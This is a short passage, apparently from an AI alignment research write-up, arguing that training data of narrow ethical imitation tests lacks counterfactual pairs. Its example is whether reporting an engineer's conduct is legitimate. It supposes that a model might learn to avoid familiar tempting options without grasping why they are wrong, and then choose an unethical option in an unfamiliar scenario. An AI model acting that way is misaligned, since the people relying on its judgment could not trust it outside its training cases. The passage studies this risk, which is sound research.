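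These results suggest that narrow data is risky, but they don't directly test counterfactual pairs. In every imitation test, the right choice was to avoid the unethical option. The data had no matching case in which the same action was legitimate, such as reporting an engineer's conduct because company policy required it. A model could therefore learn to avoid a familiar kind of tempting option without learning what made it wrong. Matched cases would remove that shortcut, but if they covered only a few kinds of scenario, a model could still fail in an unfamiliar one.
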